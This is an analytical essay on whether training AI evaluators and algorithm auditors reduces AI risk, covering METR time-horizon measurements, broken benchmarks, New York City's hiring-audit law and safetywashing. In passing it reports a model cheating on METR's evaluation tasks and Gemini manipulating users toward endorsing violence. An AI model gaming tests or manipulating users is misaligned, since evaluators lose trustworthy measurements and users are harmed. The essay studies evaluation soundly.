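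The next difficulty was deciding what counted as success. GPT-5.6 Sol, the largest of OpenAI's July models, cheated on some of the tasks when METR tested it before release. Its time horizon was 11.3 hours if METR counted those attempts as failures, 71 hours (with a confidence interval of 13 to 11,400 hours) if it excluded them, and more than 270 hours if it counted them as successes. These results range from a day and a half of human work to almost seven weeks, and METR did not consider any of them robust.

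The 16-hour limit applies to METR's older collection of tasks. METR has since added much longer and more open-ended ones, but its researchers remain worried. In November, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) reported in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that the capabilities most relevant to automating AI research were also getting harder to measure.

Other tests contained mistakes. In June 2026 the research organisation Epoch AI corrected errors in 42 per cent of the problems in its FrontierMath benchmark. In July OpenAI estimated that about 30 per cent of the public tasks in SWE-bench Pro, a harder variant of the SWE-bench software test, were broken. If broken tasks reject every correct solution, a perfect programmer would score only 70 per cent on such a test, and a safeguard triggered by a score of 75 per cent would never take effect. Neither benchmark tests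 directly for a dangerous capability, but Apollo notes that evaluators often use software benchmarks as a proxy for a model's ability to work autonomously and speed up AI research.

### Would more trained evaluators have helped?

These failures are strong evidence that existing tests are inadequate, but weaker evidence for training, because a test can fail for lack of money, time, access or willing experts even if its designers are good. Apollo wrote in *The Evals Gap* that the problems were solvable with "more resources, people, and time", but it asked for direct funding of evaluations, government budgets for hiring, larger teams inside AI companies and stronger market incentives. Its earlier essay recommended research grants and collaboration. Open Philanthropy's three funding areas didn't include courses either. Supporters of training can reasonably reply that somebody has to fill the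 jobs this money creates, but that is an extra step in the argument, and these documents contain no defence of it.

The best evidence that skill matters is a statistical reanalysis. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Fithian (2026) reanalysed results for 26 AI systems on METR's 228 tasks without assuming that difficulty rises linearly with the logarithm of the time humans take. He found that difficulty for AI barely changes between 2-minute and 30-minute tasks, then rises steadily. Going from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. His estimates also predicted results better on held-out data. He needed no new tasks or special access, and one of his main tools was item response theory.

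In March 2026 METR reported that correcting a statistical error in its model had lowered recent time horizons by up to 20 per cent. Another trained reviewer might have caught the error sooner. But 20 per cent is small compared with a confidence interval of 5 to 66 hours, which no statistician could have narrowed much without more long tasks.

José Hernández-Orallo, who leads the Valencia programme, blames a lack of knowledge for the state of AI evaluation. He told Transformer, for its article *Are AI scheming evaluations broken*, that the field was "in disarray", mostly because some people were ignoring lessons from the past. He has a stake in this diagnosis, but Fithian's work gives it some independent support.

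AI systems don't yet seem able to design new evaluations well. When METR asked models to try, its staff judged none of the results useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). This is some reason to teach people to design tests, and to be wary of courses that teach them to have a language model write the questions.

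Lee calculated that METR, which pays programmers at least $50 an hour, would spend at least $8,000 to time one person on a 160-hour task. Timing three people on each of 30 such tasks, to take a hypothetical example, would cost at least $720,000, which is well within the range of a single Open Philanthropy grant. Lee suspected that paying experienced programmers would be easier than finding ones willing to spend weeks on a test, since many would have to leave their jobs to do it. A course for evaluators does nothing about that shortage, and it would not easily supply the mathematicians needed to check FrontierMath.

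The speed of AI progress is a bigger obstacle. METR's original chart showed time horizons doubling about every four months, according to Newsroom America. At that rate, extending a set of tasks from 16 hours to 160 would keep it useful for about thirteen months, because a tenfold increase is 3.3 doublings. Timing a single person on the longest task would take up one of those months. Testing each new model then takes METR at least a week or two, since runs crash, tasks need repairs and people have to review suspected cheating. In spring 2026 METR listed three recent models without a time horizon, including GPT-5.5, and it cites "limited capacity" as a reason for such gaps. More staff would help with the reviews and repairs. But the Valencia course lasted about as long as one doubling, so a programme that teaches people to use today's tests but not to build new ones could be out of date before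 its graduates find work.

Training does even less to secure access to developers. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) says that deep access to four leading developers, along with broad analysis, allowed METR to reach conclusions about risk with fewer caveats than in earlier work. A developer can refuse that access to even a highly skilled evaluator. The report also says that strong interest from candidates helped METR hire excellent researchers, so at least one leading employer was recruiting well. Coefficient Giving, meanwhile, has been looking for founders through a scheme called Project Tailwind to build institutions for safety problems that nobody is responsible for. A newly trained evaluator usually needs the backing of such an institution before a developer will grant them access.

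Regulators may have more room for trained people. Founders Pledge, which advises donors, says the EU AI Office lacks the capacity to enforce safety standards on manipulation by AI, and that non-profits have stepped in to help. It gave $500,000 to one of them, FAR.AI, which had earlier found that Google's Gemini would manipulate users into endorsing mass violence while refusing a direct request to do so. Founders Pledge reports that Google then built its own manipulation tests and cut Gemini's compliance on those topics by more than 50 percentage points. Founders Pledge is describing a project it chose to fund, and a lower compliance rate does not show that an atrocity was prevented. Still, a small outside team found a problem that the developer went on to fix, which is what supporters of training hope for.

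### A small chance of preventing an enormous harm

Supporters of training can accept that a programme will probably make no difference to whether a catastrophe happens and still think it worth paying for because of its expected value, the average of its possible outcomes weighted by their probability. They therefore don't need to show that a lack of evaluators is usually the obstacle to preventing a catastrophe.

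Suppose, using invented numbers, that a programme costs $2 million and lowers the probability of an AI catastrophe that would kill a billion people by one in a million. Multiplying one billion by one in a million gives 1,000 expected lives saved, at $2,000 each. If the best alternative saves a life for $5,000, the programme is the better buy, even though it has only a tiny chance of changing anything. A city that builds flood barriers against a once-in-a-thousand-years storm reasons similarly.

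The trouble is where the one in a million comes from. It might be the product of three guesses:

- a 1 per cent chance that AI will cause a catastrophe which a sound evaluation could have prevented
- a 1 per cent chance that, in such a case, the evaluation fails for want of a skilled evaluator
- a 1 per cent chance that this particular programme would have supplied that person

Nobody has good evidence for any of these three guesses, and their errors multiply. The table shows the result if all three are five times higher or five times lower.

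| Each guess | Reduction in probability | Expected lives saved | Cost per life |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 per cent | 125 in a million | 125,000 | $16 |
| 1 per cent | 1 in a million | 1,000 | $2,000 |
| 0.2 per cent | 8 in a billion | 8 | $250,000 |

A funder who accepts the top row should pay for as many courses as it can find, while one who accepts the bottom row should close them. No observation could settle their disagreement, because no one can measure a one-in-a-million change in the probability of something that has never happened.

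The programme can also do net harm, because the same skills can be used to make models more capable. The calculation multiplies a small harm by a billion, just as it does a small benefit. If graduates who went on to make models more capable raised the probability of catastrophe by two in a million, the programme in the example would cause a net 1,000 expected deaths.

The size of the catastrophe also doesn't favour training over other ways of preventing it. The same $2 million could pay programmers to attempt long tasks, or engineers to build a secure way for outsiders to examine a model. Like training, each has some small chance of averting the same billion deaths, so the comparison depends on how often evaluations fail because nobody had the skills to do them properly. Judging by the failures of 2026, this does happen, but a shortage of time, access or long tasks seems to be the more common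 cause.

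## Training auditors of AI systems in use: the programmes and the case from present harms

People who want more auditors of AI systems in use can argue from present harms, without estimating the probability of a catastrophe. For example, employers already use software to sort job applicants. If it rejects one group much more often than another, someone with the right records can count the rejections, and the people it rejected may be able to sue. Companies and professional bodies sell certificates in auditing such systems, mostly to people who already work in compliance, risk management or IT audit.

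### The certificates

BABL AI, an American company that audits algorithms, sells an auditor certification based on five online courses. They cover how AI systems work, risk and impact assessment, governance, the statistics of testing for bias and accuracy, and auditing. Each course takes about 30 hours, for a total of about 150 hours before the final project, compared with at least 375 hours for the Valencia diploma.

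Students learn largely to check other people's evidence, whereas an evaluator at the AI Security Institute would run the tests. Suppose a company claims that its hiring software treats men and women alike, and supplies supporting documents. The auditor looks for a "material misstatement", an error or omission serious enough to mislead someone who relies on the claim. The method comes from financial auditing, and BABL AI teaches ISAE 3000, the international standard for assurance work on subjects other than company accounts.

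Anyone may take the courses, and a score above 70 per cent earns a certificate of completion. For the full certification, students must also complete a project, pass an exam and sign a code of conduct, according to BABL AI's *AI and Algorithm Certificate Program*. In its course listing, the company adds an exit interview and asks for an undergraduate degree or equivalent, with basic calculus and statistics. Students can buy the courses individually or as a discounted package. BABL AI warns that the training doesn't prepare anyone to audit algorithms without supervision from a more experienced auditor.

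In March 2026 BABL AI added a more technical bootcamp in testing and red-teaming. According to Werner (2026), in *BABL AI Announces New AI Test, Evaluation & Red Teaming Specialist Bootcamp*, it was to last five weeks and take at most 30 people, at $3,000 each. Applicants sit an entrance exam and should already know some Python, statistics and AI assurance. Participants start from a description of how a client uses an AI system, work out what could go wrong, decide which tests would be valid, and test and attack the system. This is much closer to an evaluator's job than the five courses. The first participants were to receive a completion certificate and priority access to the exam for a full certification, which the company was still developing with their help.

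ISACA, a professional association for IT auditors, offers a certificate called Advanced in AI Audit to people who already have an audit or accounting qualification. Holders of ISACA's Certified Information Systems Auditor credential can apply, as can certified accountants and internal auditors who work in IT audit or advisory roles. The certificate has three parts: AI governance and risk, AI operations, and AI auditing tools and techniques. The third part is mainly about using AI to plan audits, draw samples and write reports, which is a different skill from auditing AI. ISACA's description has no warning about supervision like BABL AI's, but the certificate is open only to qualified auditors and accountants.

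Lead-auditor courses for ISO/IEC 42001 teach people to audit an organisation's management of AI, including its policies, responsibilities and records. PECB, a certification body, sells a self-paced online version that ends in an exam. The American cybersecurity agency CISA lists it in a training catalogue. The listed objectives include interpreting the standard, running an audit from planning to closure, and managing a series of audits. A company can conform to a management standard by having sound procedures, so passing such an audit doesn't show that any particular hiring tool is fair.

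ForHumanity, a non-profit that writes standards for algorithm audits, also certifies individual auditors. BABL AI lists its founder, Shea Brown, as a fellow and board member of ForHumanity.

### Who takes the courses, and who pays

BABL AI says its certification is for governance, risk and compliance staff at companies that build or use high-risk AI. It also recommends the course to consultants, procurement specialists and venture capital employees. Graduates quoted in its advertising include an AI governance expert at ING Bank, a technology lawyer, a manager at the retailer Target and an adviser at GIZ, the German development agency. The company chose these people to attract others like them, so they aren't a representative sample. BABL AI tells prospective students that many employers will pay for the course, and advises them on how to ask.

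Coefficient Giving, by contrast, funds the Valencia and ARENA courses, and ARENA tries to pick people who will work on AI safety. A certifier that charges fees has less reason to ask what its students will do afterwards.

Compliance staff can use their training immediately because they already have the job. A bank employee who reviews hiring software can ask better questions of the next supplier, whereas an ARENA graduate may still need to find an employer. Somebody at the bank would probably have reviewed the software anyway, so the training makes a difference only if the employee does the job better. The employee also isn't an independent auditor, so outsiders have less reason to trust the bank's review, though it may find real problems.

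People's willingness to pay for these courses suggests that they value the certificates, which can help someone win a promotion or reassure a client without improving their audits. ISACA justifies its certificate largely on career grounds. It cites forecasts of 170 million new jobs over five years, reports a shortage of AI training, and promises to help auditors "future-proof" their skills. Fees also exclude some of the people with most reason to examine these systems, such as volunteers at a group that represents rejected applicants.

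### The case from present harms

Much of the literature on algorithm auditing builds on *Gender Shades* (2018), in which Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru tested three commercial programs that guess a person's gender from a photograph. They collected 1,270 photographs of members of parliament in three African and three European countries. The programs misclassified at most 0.8 per cent of lighter-skinned men but up to 34.7 per cent of darker-skinned women. In 2019, Inioluwa Deborah Raji and Buolamwini published a second test of the same companies' products, which found that error rates for darker-skinned women had fallen by 17.7 to 30.4 percentage points.

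This is unusually good evidence that an audit can change what developers do, although better performance on photographs of politicians doesn't prove that anyone suffered less harm. The auditors were outside researchers whom the companies had not hired, and they needed only the access any customer had.

People harmed by hiring software also have legal claims now. Legal 500's *State And Local Laws Protecting Workers In The Age Of AI* (2026) explains that American federal law already protects an applicant whom software rejects before any human sees the application. Since January 2026, using AI in employment decisions has also been a civil rights violation in Illinois if the effects are discriminatory, according to National Law Review's *States Take Aim at AI in Employment Decisions* (2026). But a rejected applicant usually can't see how the software scored everyone else. Someone with access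 to the records and enough statistical training has to find out, and supporters of auditor training want to train people who can do this.

The argument from present harms has an advantage over the argument from catastrophe, because people can check an audit's findings. If an auditor reports that a hiring tool treats groups equally, later hiring records can show that the auditor was wrong. But the argument doesn't establish that auditors should be certificate-holders who work for the companies they examine.

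In *Who Audits the Auditors?* (2022), Sasha Costanza-Chock, Raji and Buolamwini surveyed 152 people involved in algorithm audits and interviewed ten leaders in the field. They found audits so poorly defined that a company's claim to have had one was hard to verify. One of their six recommendations was to evaluate auditors formally and perhaps accredit them. The others were to:

- require independent audits against clear standards
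- tell people when an algorithm is making decisions about them
- publish the main findings of audits
- take account of real-world harm, partly through incident reports
- involve the people most likely to be harmed

Certificates address only the recommendation about auditors' competence. By 2024 some researchers worried about who would benefit from the demand for audits. *Law and the Emerging Political Economy of Algorithmic Audits* (2024) describes a field driven largely by traditional auditors, standard-setting, share prices and venture capital. *Addressing the regulatory gap* (2024) argues that audits by researchers and civil society are vital alongside those that consultants sell.

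### New York City's test

New York City's Local Law 144 tests the argument because it created a legal demand for auditors. The city enacted the law in December 2021, and its rules took effect on 5 July 2023, according to *Roundtable with Audit Industry Stakeholders* (2023), slides from the Department of Consumer and Worker Protection (DCWP), which enforces the law. An employer that uses an automated tool to screen candidates for a job or promotion must have an independent auditor check the tool for bias every year and publish a summary of the results.

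The auditor's main task is to calculate an impact ratio for each sex, each racial or ethnic group and each combination of the two. This ratio is the percentage of the group that the tool selects, divided by the percentage for the group with the highest selection rate. If the tool gives scores instead, the auditor uses the percentage of each group that scores above the median. A ratio below 0.8 fails the "four-fifths rule", a rule of thumb in American discrimination cases. Local Law 144 sets no minimum ratio and doesn't require employers to act on a bad result, as National Law Review's *The Impact of New York Anti-Discrimination Amendments on AI Use* notes.

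Cen and Alur (2024) point out in *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* that the law leaves much to the auditor, including how to get access to the system, what evidence to collect and how to interpret it. The auditor's skill ought therefore to matter under such a law.

Soon after the law took effect, Wright and colleagues (2024), in *Null Compliance*, had 155 students look for audits as job-seekers might, spending up to 30 minutes on each employer's website and job listings. The students checked 391 employers and found 18 audit reports and 13 of the notices that employers must give candidates. The sample favoured companies that hire Cornell University graduates, so results may differ in other sectors.

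The other 373 employers may not have broken the law, because it covers a tool only if the employer relies on its output alone, gives that output more weight than any other criterion, or uses it to overrule other conclusions, including those reached by people. Of two employers using the same software, one can escape the law by saying that its recruiters give the score no more weight than an interview. Of the 26 employers that answered the researchers' questions, 23 said the law didn't apply to them. Wright and colleagues call the result "null compliance", because an outsider can't tell whether a missing audit is a violation.

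Only nine of the 386 impact ratios in the published reports were below 0.8, but these reports may not be typical. People in the audit industry told the researchers' collaborators that many tools, perhaps most, fail the four-fifths rule. Several audit firms also had clients who paid for an audit and then didn't publish it. An employer may have good legal reasons for this. The city can fine it up to $1,500 a day for not publishing, whereas publishing a bad ratio could provide evidence for a much more expensive discrimination case.

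For *Auditing the Audits*, Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues (2025) spent hundreds of hours over more than a year collecting every audit they could find, and ended up with 44 reports containing 116 audits by 11 auditors. BABL AI produced 16 per cent of the reports, making it the third most common auditor. In this larger collection, 53 per cent of audits had at least one ratio below 0.8. The two studies are compatible because each audit contains many ratios, and a single one below 0.8 is enough for the audit to count towards the 53 per cent.

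Many of the audits were poor. At least one used random numbers in place of applicants' scores, and another used test data in which every group had the same selection rate. In some tables, the selection rate did not equal the number of people selected divided by the number who applied. More than half of the audits had an impact ratio above 1, which should be impossible if every group is compared with the most successful one.

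Missing data was a bigger problem. In 83 per cent of audits, some applicants' race or sex was unknown, and in several these applicants outnumbered the rest. Gerchick and colleagues calculated how much this could matter. If x applicants have no recorded race, the true selection rate for a given group must lie between two extremes:

selected / (applied + x) ≤ true rate ≤ (selected + x) / (applied + x)

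The lower limit assumes that all the unknown applicants belonged to the group and that the tool rejected them, while the upper limit assumes that it selected them all. For example, if the tool selected 40 of a group's 100 known applicants and another 100 have no recorded race, the true rate could be from 20 to 70 per cent. On this basis, 70 per cent of the impact ratios could have been below 0.8. The researchers acknowledge that the assumption is extreme. If the unknown applicants had the same mix of groups as the known ones, the figure would be 28 per cent.

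In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller, the state's chief auditor, published a review of how well the city had enforced the law. DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026), a law firm's summary for employers, reports that the city had examined 32 companies' published audits and found one problem. The state's reviewers found at least 17 potential problems in the same audits. They also found that 75 per cent of their test calls to the city's complaints line never reached the department.

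Timko and Schmidt report in *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements* that some of the 17 problems concerned audit quality and auditor independence. They write for DCI Consulting, which sells these audits and would benefit from stricter enforcement. The city department replied that it saw no evidence of widespread violations and lacked the resources to look for them without complaints. It accepted ten of the 13 recommendations in full and one in part, but declined to investigate all the potential violations the state had found.

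Enforcement may now improve. The mayor has since given the department more money and staff, and its new commissioner has made algorithmic decisions an early focus, as WilmerHale's *Don’t Try This In New York City* (2026) reported in November.

### Were trained auditors missing?

Better training could have prevented some of these failures, but most had other causes.

| Problem | Would better-trained auditors have helped? |
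|---|---|
| Selection rates that don't match the numbers in the same table | Yes, a basic check would have caught them |
| Impact ratios above 1 | Partly, but auditors also interpreted the rules differently |
| Random numbers used as scores | Yes, if the auditor was willing to turn down the work |
| Applicants with no recorded race or sex | They could have reported the uncertainty, but not recovered the data |
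| Employers who decide that the law doesn't cover them | No |
| Clients who pay for an audit and don't publish it | No |
| City officials who overlook problems in audits | No, but training the officials might have |

The calculations are simple enough that Eticas, an auditing company, has built software to do them. *What we learned while automating bias detection in AI hiring systems* (Galdon Clavell and González Sendino, 2025) describes the software and the problems that still needed human judgement, including whether the data were reliable and which groups they covered. If software does the arithmetic, a good auditor is most useful for refusing to report a number with confidence when the data are bad.

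Auditors also need access to the systems they audit. Most employers rent their hiring software, and the law puts duties on the employer, not the supplier. Wright and colleagues note that employers and their auditors usually lack direct access to the model or its training data. Gerchick and colleagues recommend that future laws let auditors run any test they choose through a secure connection, without seeing the company's trade secrets.

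The clearest shortage of skill was among city officials, who missed at least 16 potential problems that state reviewers found in the same audits. Even here, a lack of training may not have been the main obstacle. The city had a workbook for investigating such cases and a technology office that could have advised the officials, but they used neither. Few certificates seem to be designed for such officials, though a course on how to read an audit critically might have helped that department more than another certified auditor outside it.

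It is also unclear whether the law reduced discrimination. One employer told Wright and colleagues that it had stopped using such tools for jobs in the city, and Columbia News Service's *City's Law on AI Hiring Tools Prompts Wary Employers to Step Back* found others that had avoided them even though the law was not being enforced. Applicants benefited only if the recruiters who replaced the software were fairer, and nobody was required to measure that. New York City Council's *A Local Law To conduct a study and publish a report* (2026) orders a study of how these tools affect employees.

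### Auditors paid by the companies they audit

Local Law 144 requires an auditor with no financial interest in the employer or the outcome of the audit, but the employer still chooses and pays the auditor. An auditor who reports embarrassing results may not get next year's contract. Gerchick and colleagues call for safeguards against "opinion shopping", in which a company looks for the auditor most likely to give it the answer it wants. *Outsider Oversight* (2022) argues that other industries provide ample evidence of the risks when companies choose, pay or employ their auditors, or hide findings behind non-disclosure agreements.

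The best evidence on auditor independence comes from a pollution experiment that Wright and colleagues cite. In Gujarat, India, factories chose and paid the auditors who measured their emissions. Esther Duflo and colleagues (2013) found that these auditors tended to report readings just below the legal limit when the real figures were higher. For a randomly chosen group of factories, the researchers assigned the auditors themselves, paid them from a central fund and rechecked some of their readings. These auditors reported more honestly, and the factories cut their pollution.

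The experiment changed the auditors' incentives without changing their knowledge, and both the audits and air quality improved. Because it changed several incentives at once, it doesn't show which mattered most. Skill probably matters more in auditing AI than in measuring smoke, because there is more room for honest disagreement about whether a tool is fair. But the result seriously challenges the expectation that training alone will fix audits. A well-trained auditor with the wrong incentives may just be better at finding a defensible way to give the client what it wants.

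### Do certificates make weak audits look stronger?

Critics use the term "audit washing" for audits that make a system look trustworthy without properly testing it. Gerchick and colleagues found a supplier that said its audit had ensured its screening features were "not influenced by any biases", although the public version left out the number of applicants in each group. Another auditor said tools had passed its standards even when most applicants' race or sex was unknown, and the researchers found no published audit in which that auditor had failed a tool. Certificates for auditors could make this worse, because a job applicant or procurement officer who can't judge the statistics may trust the auditor's credentials instead, and a certificate that required about 150 hours of study can look much like one that took years to earn.

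The small size of the field adds to the worry. Shea Brown runs a company that sells audits and teaches auditors, sits on the board of a body that writes audit standards, and helped found the International Association of Algorithmic Auditors. In a new profession the same few experts often hold several roles, and there is no sign that Brown has misused these positions. But someone has to be free to say that the standards are too low or that a graduate's audit is bad, which is harder if the same people set the standards, teach them and sell audits.

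BABL AI justifies its training by arguing that ordinary audit standards protect independence and professional conduct, but that most auditors don't know enough about AI to apply those standards to AI systems. ISACA makes the same point about IT auditors. Both certifiers can therefore reply that if these people are going to audit AI systems anyway, it is better that they know what they are doing. BABL AI can add that it requires a code of conduct and openly says that its graduates need supervision.

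The reply is convincing if the alternative is an untrained auditor. It is less convincing if a regulator accepts a commercial audit in place of an inspection because the auditor is certified, or if an employer decides for the same reason that it needn't let outside researchers in. Even so, few of the critics object to qualifications as such. Costanza-Chock, Raji and Buolamwini suggested accreditation, and Gerchick and colleagues mention licensing as one way to protect auditors' independence. Unlike the holder of a course certificate, a licensed auditor who does bad work can lose the right to audit.

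A certifier could also test whether its graduates do better audits. Gerchick and colleagues published the results of all 116 audits, with the auditor's name where they could find it. Someone would still have to record who at each auditing firm held a certificate and count the errors in the audits.

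## The case against counting evaluator training as safety work

Funders who want to prevent an AI catastrophe have limited money, so evaluator training competes with technical research, political campaigning and test development. Some critics think training shouldn't get any of this money because it isn't safety work. Their five main objections mostly concern evaluation in general, but they apply to training too, since training evaluators can reduce danger only if evaluation does.

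### Measuring a danger does not reduce it

An evaluation changes nothing until somebody acts on it. In its published account of how its evaluations would reduce risk, Apollo Research assumed that regulations would require outside audits, as well as action when the results were worrying. In a forum post, *why ai evaluation regimes are bad*, an adviser to ControlAI, a group that campaigns against superintelligent AI, replied that no such regulation existed. The adviser also knew of no case in which an outside evaluation had blocked, delayed or constrained a model before release.

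The adviser also thinks that evaluators do damage by doing a job that belongs to developers. If experts disagree about whether a research programme could kill everyone, the companies running it ought to prove that it won't. Outside testing reverses the burden of proof, because development continues until somebody shows that a particular model is dangerous. It can also make companies look more closely supervised than they are. Insiders told the adviser that evaluators would lose their access to models if they criticised a developer in public.

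Leicht, in *The AI Eval Political Economy*, supports evaluation but worries about what happens when alarming results have no consequences. He was writing soon after OpenAI released o1 despite evaluators' concerns about the model. If o1 went on to cause no serious damage, he pointed out, opponents of regulation could use that as a reason to ignore the next warning.

The adviser's claim about regulation was too strong. A commenter called GenericModel listed laws in the EU, California, New York, Texas and South Korea, and said evaluators had often helped get such laws passed. Another commenter argued that lawmakers find it easier to require testing when competent testers already exist. GenericModel compared AI to medicines. Since 1962, American drug companies have had to prove that a product is effective as well as safe, but Congress imposed that rule only after a public scandal and decades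 of weaker laws. On this view, evaluators are laying the groundwork for a time when developers carry the burden of proof. Developers have also fixed some faults that government testers found before release.

Another worry is that the wrong people act on the results. *Measuring Is Not Enough Anymore* (2026), by someone who had built a task for METR, examines who uses METR's time-horizon chart. Among the most influential users were two investors at Sequoia, a venture capital firm, who presented progress on long tasks as the best trend to bet on. The writer concluded, with some uncertainty, that the chart increases the risk of catastrophe by attracting money to more capable models. The writer also acknowledged the best counter-argument, which is that governments use the chart too. A few well-known readers are weak evidence of the chart's overall effect, and investors had many other reasons to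 put money into AI. But the essay usefully distinguishes measuring models' general capabilities from running tests that imply a specific change. For example, if a test shows that people can't monitor what a model is doing, the developer knows what to improve.

The objection is therefore strong against training people to publish scores that nobody has to respond to. It is much weaker if the trainee works for a regulator, or for a company that has promised to act when a model reaches a certain score. Courses could also help with Leicht's worry. He wants evaluations to lead to clear recommendations, ranging from unrestricted release to no release, and people can learn to write those.

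### The same skills improve models

In one test of hacking ability, GPT-4 Turbo exploited only 5 per cent of a set of software vulnerabilities. When Project Naptime gave the model better scaffolding, it exploited 71 per cent at the first attempt and all of them when it could try repeatedly. Barnett and Thiergart (2024), in *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do*, use this case to show how much a test can miss. The case also shows how valuable the dual-use skill of building scaffolding could be to a developer, since it improved the results without retraining the model.

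Evaluators need to be good at elicitation, because otherwise their results are falsely reassuring. But if they publish effective methods, they tell everyone how to build a better agent. Their tasks can also help developers, because a difficult task that a computer can grade is good material for reinforcement learning.

Defenders can reply that large developers already employ many people to do this, with far more computing power than an outside tester has. One more evaluator adds very little to what those companies can do, but may add a lot to a small organisation that checks their claims. This argument is plausible for graduates who stay in outside testing, but it doesn't apply to those who join a developer's product team.

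ARENA tries to prevent that by admitting people who seem likely to work on safety. When its 2026 course ended, 25 of the 26 participants had, or intended to look for, a job in AI safety, and the other planned to work where AI safety overlaps with biosecurity. But participants told the organisers this on the last day of a course about AI safety, and their intentions can change when a better-paid offer arrives. "AI safety" also includes jobs at companies that build frontier models, where safety research and product development can be hard to separate.

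Evidence about where evaluators go on to work is mostly anecdotal. The ControlAI adviser reports that two of Apollo's co-founders left for Goodfire, an interpretability company, and that another member of staff went to Google DeepMind. People also move in the other direction. METR's chief executive, for example, previously worked at DeepMind and OpenAI. GenericModel replied that expertise is rare and that staff move between financial regulators and banks in the same way. The adviser described Goodfire as using interpretability to improve capabilities, while GenericModel thought this was only part of what it does. Given such disagreements, even a complete record of graduates' jobs would not settle which ones count as capability work.

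A handful of names can't tell us how common such moves are, but it is possible to work out how common they would have to be to make a programme harmful. Suppose that a share p of graduates end up in capability work, and each of them does harm h, while each of the others does an amount of good g. The programme does more good than harm if:

p < g / (g + h)

If g and h are equal, up to half the graduates could move to a developer before the programme did net harm. If each one who moves does nine times as much harm as one who stays does good, the limit falls to a tenth. If the developer could easily have hired someone equally capable, h is close to zero and almost everyone could move without much damage. Critics who think safety skills are valuable to developers will choose a high h, and defenders who think developers have plenty of applicants a low one.

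ARENA's selection rule can lower p, but it doesn't change h. The rule is a sensible precaution, but a weak answer to the objection until somebody checks what graduates are doing two or three years later. The objection applies more strongly to lessons in building agents and scaffolding, which give a developer more of an advantage than lessons in statistics or in how to read an evaluation report.

### Safety scores that rise with capability

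Safetywashing is easiest when a bigger model automatically gets a better "safety" score. *Safetywashing* (Ren, Basart and colleagues, 2024) checked how many popular safety tests had this problem.

They began with 26 chat models and 12 tests of general ability, including tests of mathematics, medical knowledge and common sense. They put the results of each test on the same scale, with an average of 0 and a variance of 1. Next they used principal component analysis, which finds the weighted combination of tests that best captures the differences between models. A model's capability score is:

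capability score = w₁z₁ + w₂z₂ + … + w₁₂z₁₂

Each z is the model's rescaled result on one test, and each w is that test's weight. This single number accounted for about 71 per cent of the variation among the chat models.

Finally, Ren and colleagues ranked the models by capability and by their results on each safety test, and calculated how closely the two rankings agreed. A correlation of 100 per cent means identical rankings, 0 means no relationship, and a negative figure means more capable models tend to be less safe. Ren and colleagues treated anything below 40 per cent as low. For comparison, the tests of general ability had an average correlation of 67.5 per cent with one another.

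| What the test is meant to measure | Test | Correlation with capability |
|---|---|---|
| Knowledge of everyday ethics | ETHICS | 82.2% |
| Avoiding common misconceptions | TruthfulQA | 81.2% |
| Giving answers that people prefer | MT-Bench | 78.7% |
| Treating groups equally in decisions | Discrim-Eval | 33.2% |
| Resisting jailbreaks written by people | Human Jailbreaks | −31.4% |
| Not repeating the user's opinions back to them | Sycophancy | −66.8% |
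| Lacking knowledge useful for biological weapons | WMDP | −87.5% |

About half of the safety tests closely tracked capability, so developers could raise their scores on these tests just by training larger models. A test's creators can't always stop developers from presenting such gains as safety progress. One part of a bias benchmark called BBQ had a correlation of 76.8 per cent with capability. The benchmark's creators had included that part only as a comparison for the part that measures bias, but Google DeepMind reported it as a safety result.

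The choice of formula can cause the same problem. Calibration is the match between how confident a model is and how often it is right. Researchers often measure it with the Brier score, where lower is better. For a model that always states the same confidence c and is right with probability p, the score has two parts:

Brier score = (p − c)² + p(1 − p)

Only the first part of the Brier score measures calibration. Suppose one model is 60 per cent confident and right 60 per cent of the time, so it is perfectly calibrated and has a Brier score of 0.24. Another model is 85 per cent confident but right 95 per cent of the time. It is less well calibrated, yet its Brier score is better, at about 0.06. Someone who compared only the Brier scores would wrongly conclude that the second model was better calibrated. Across language models, Ren and colleagues found a correlation of 95.5 per cent between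 accuracy and the Brier score, but only 20.1 per cent between accuracy and a measure based on the first part alone.

The dangerous-capability tests at the centre of many evaluation courses do fairly well in this study. More capable models score worse on WMDP because they know more that could help someone build a weapon, so a developer can't improve a model's score by making it bigger. But the strong negative correlation also raises the question of how much such a test adds if a model's general ability already predicts most of the result. The test is most useful when a developer claims to have removed the dangerous knowledge or made the model refuse to share it, because measuring general ability can't show whether that worked.

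The study compared models from 2024 and earlier, so the exact correlations may have changed since. A high correlation also doesn't mean a test measures nothing important, since a more capable model may make fewer dangerous mistakes. Ren and colleagues argue that safety researchers should spend their time on problems that won't go away as models improve.

Some researchers have since looked for measures that are harder to misuse. *Evaluating Human-AI Safety* (2026) discusses the finding and notes that major developers often present benchmark results as signs of safety progress. It proposes measuring harmful uplift to people instead. This would be more useful, but beginners can't easily practise running uplift studies in a course.

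The best reply to the objection is that spotting these problems is part of an evaluator's job. Anyone who understands the Brier formula can see why it rewards accuracy, and anyone with results for a few dozen models can repeat Ren and colleagues' calculation. The study is therefore a reason to change what some courses teach, but it gives little reason to teach fewer people. But it does give funders grounds for suspicion. Ren and colleagues say that researchers have an incentive to describe ordinary work as safety research when they apply for grants, and people who run courses have the same incentive.

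### A clean result proves little

A test that finds nothing dangerous is weak evidence of safety, because better elicitation might have changed the result. Barnett and Thiergart, who work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a non-profit that has long warned about extinction from AI, argue that tests can set a lower bound on what a model can do but can't reliably set an upper bound. For example, GPT-4 Turbo's first score on the hacking test it mostly failed would have suggested that the model posed little danger.

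Developers also use tests as an early warning, looking for an easier skill that should appear before the dangerous one and planning to take precautions when they find it. Barnett and Thiergart describe two ways this can fail. The dangerous skill may follow the easier one before the next round of tests, or the same improvement may produce both at once.

Burden (2024), in *Evaluating AI Evaluation*, points to the number of situations in which people use general-purpose models. A tester who wanted to cover ten languages, ten subjects and ten kinds of user would have 1,000 combinations to test, and three more features with ten values each would make a million. Good results on a sample are weak evidence about combinations unlike any in the sample. Burden thinks that evaluation is necessary for safety but can't guarantee it, and that flawed tests can do harm by making people confident enough to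 use a system where they shouldn't.

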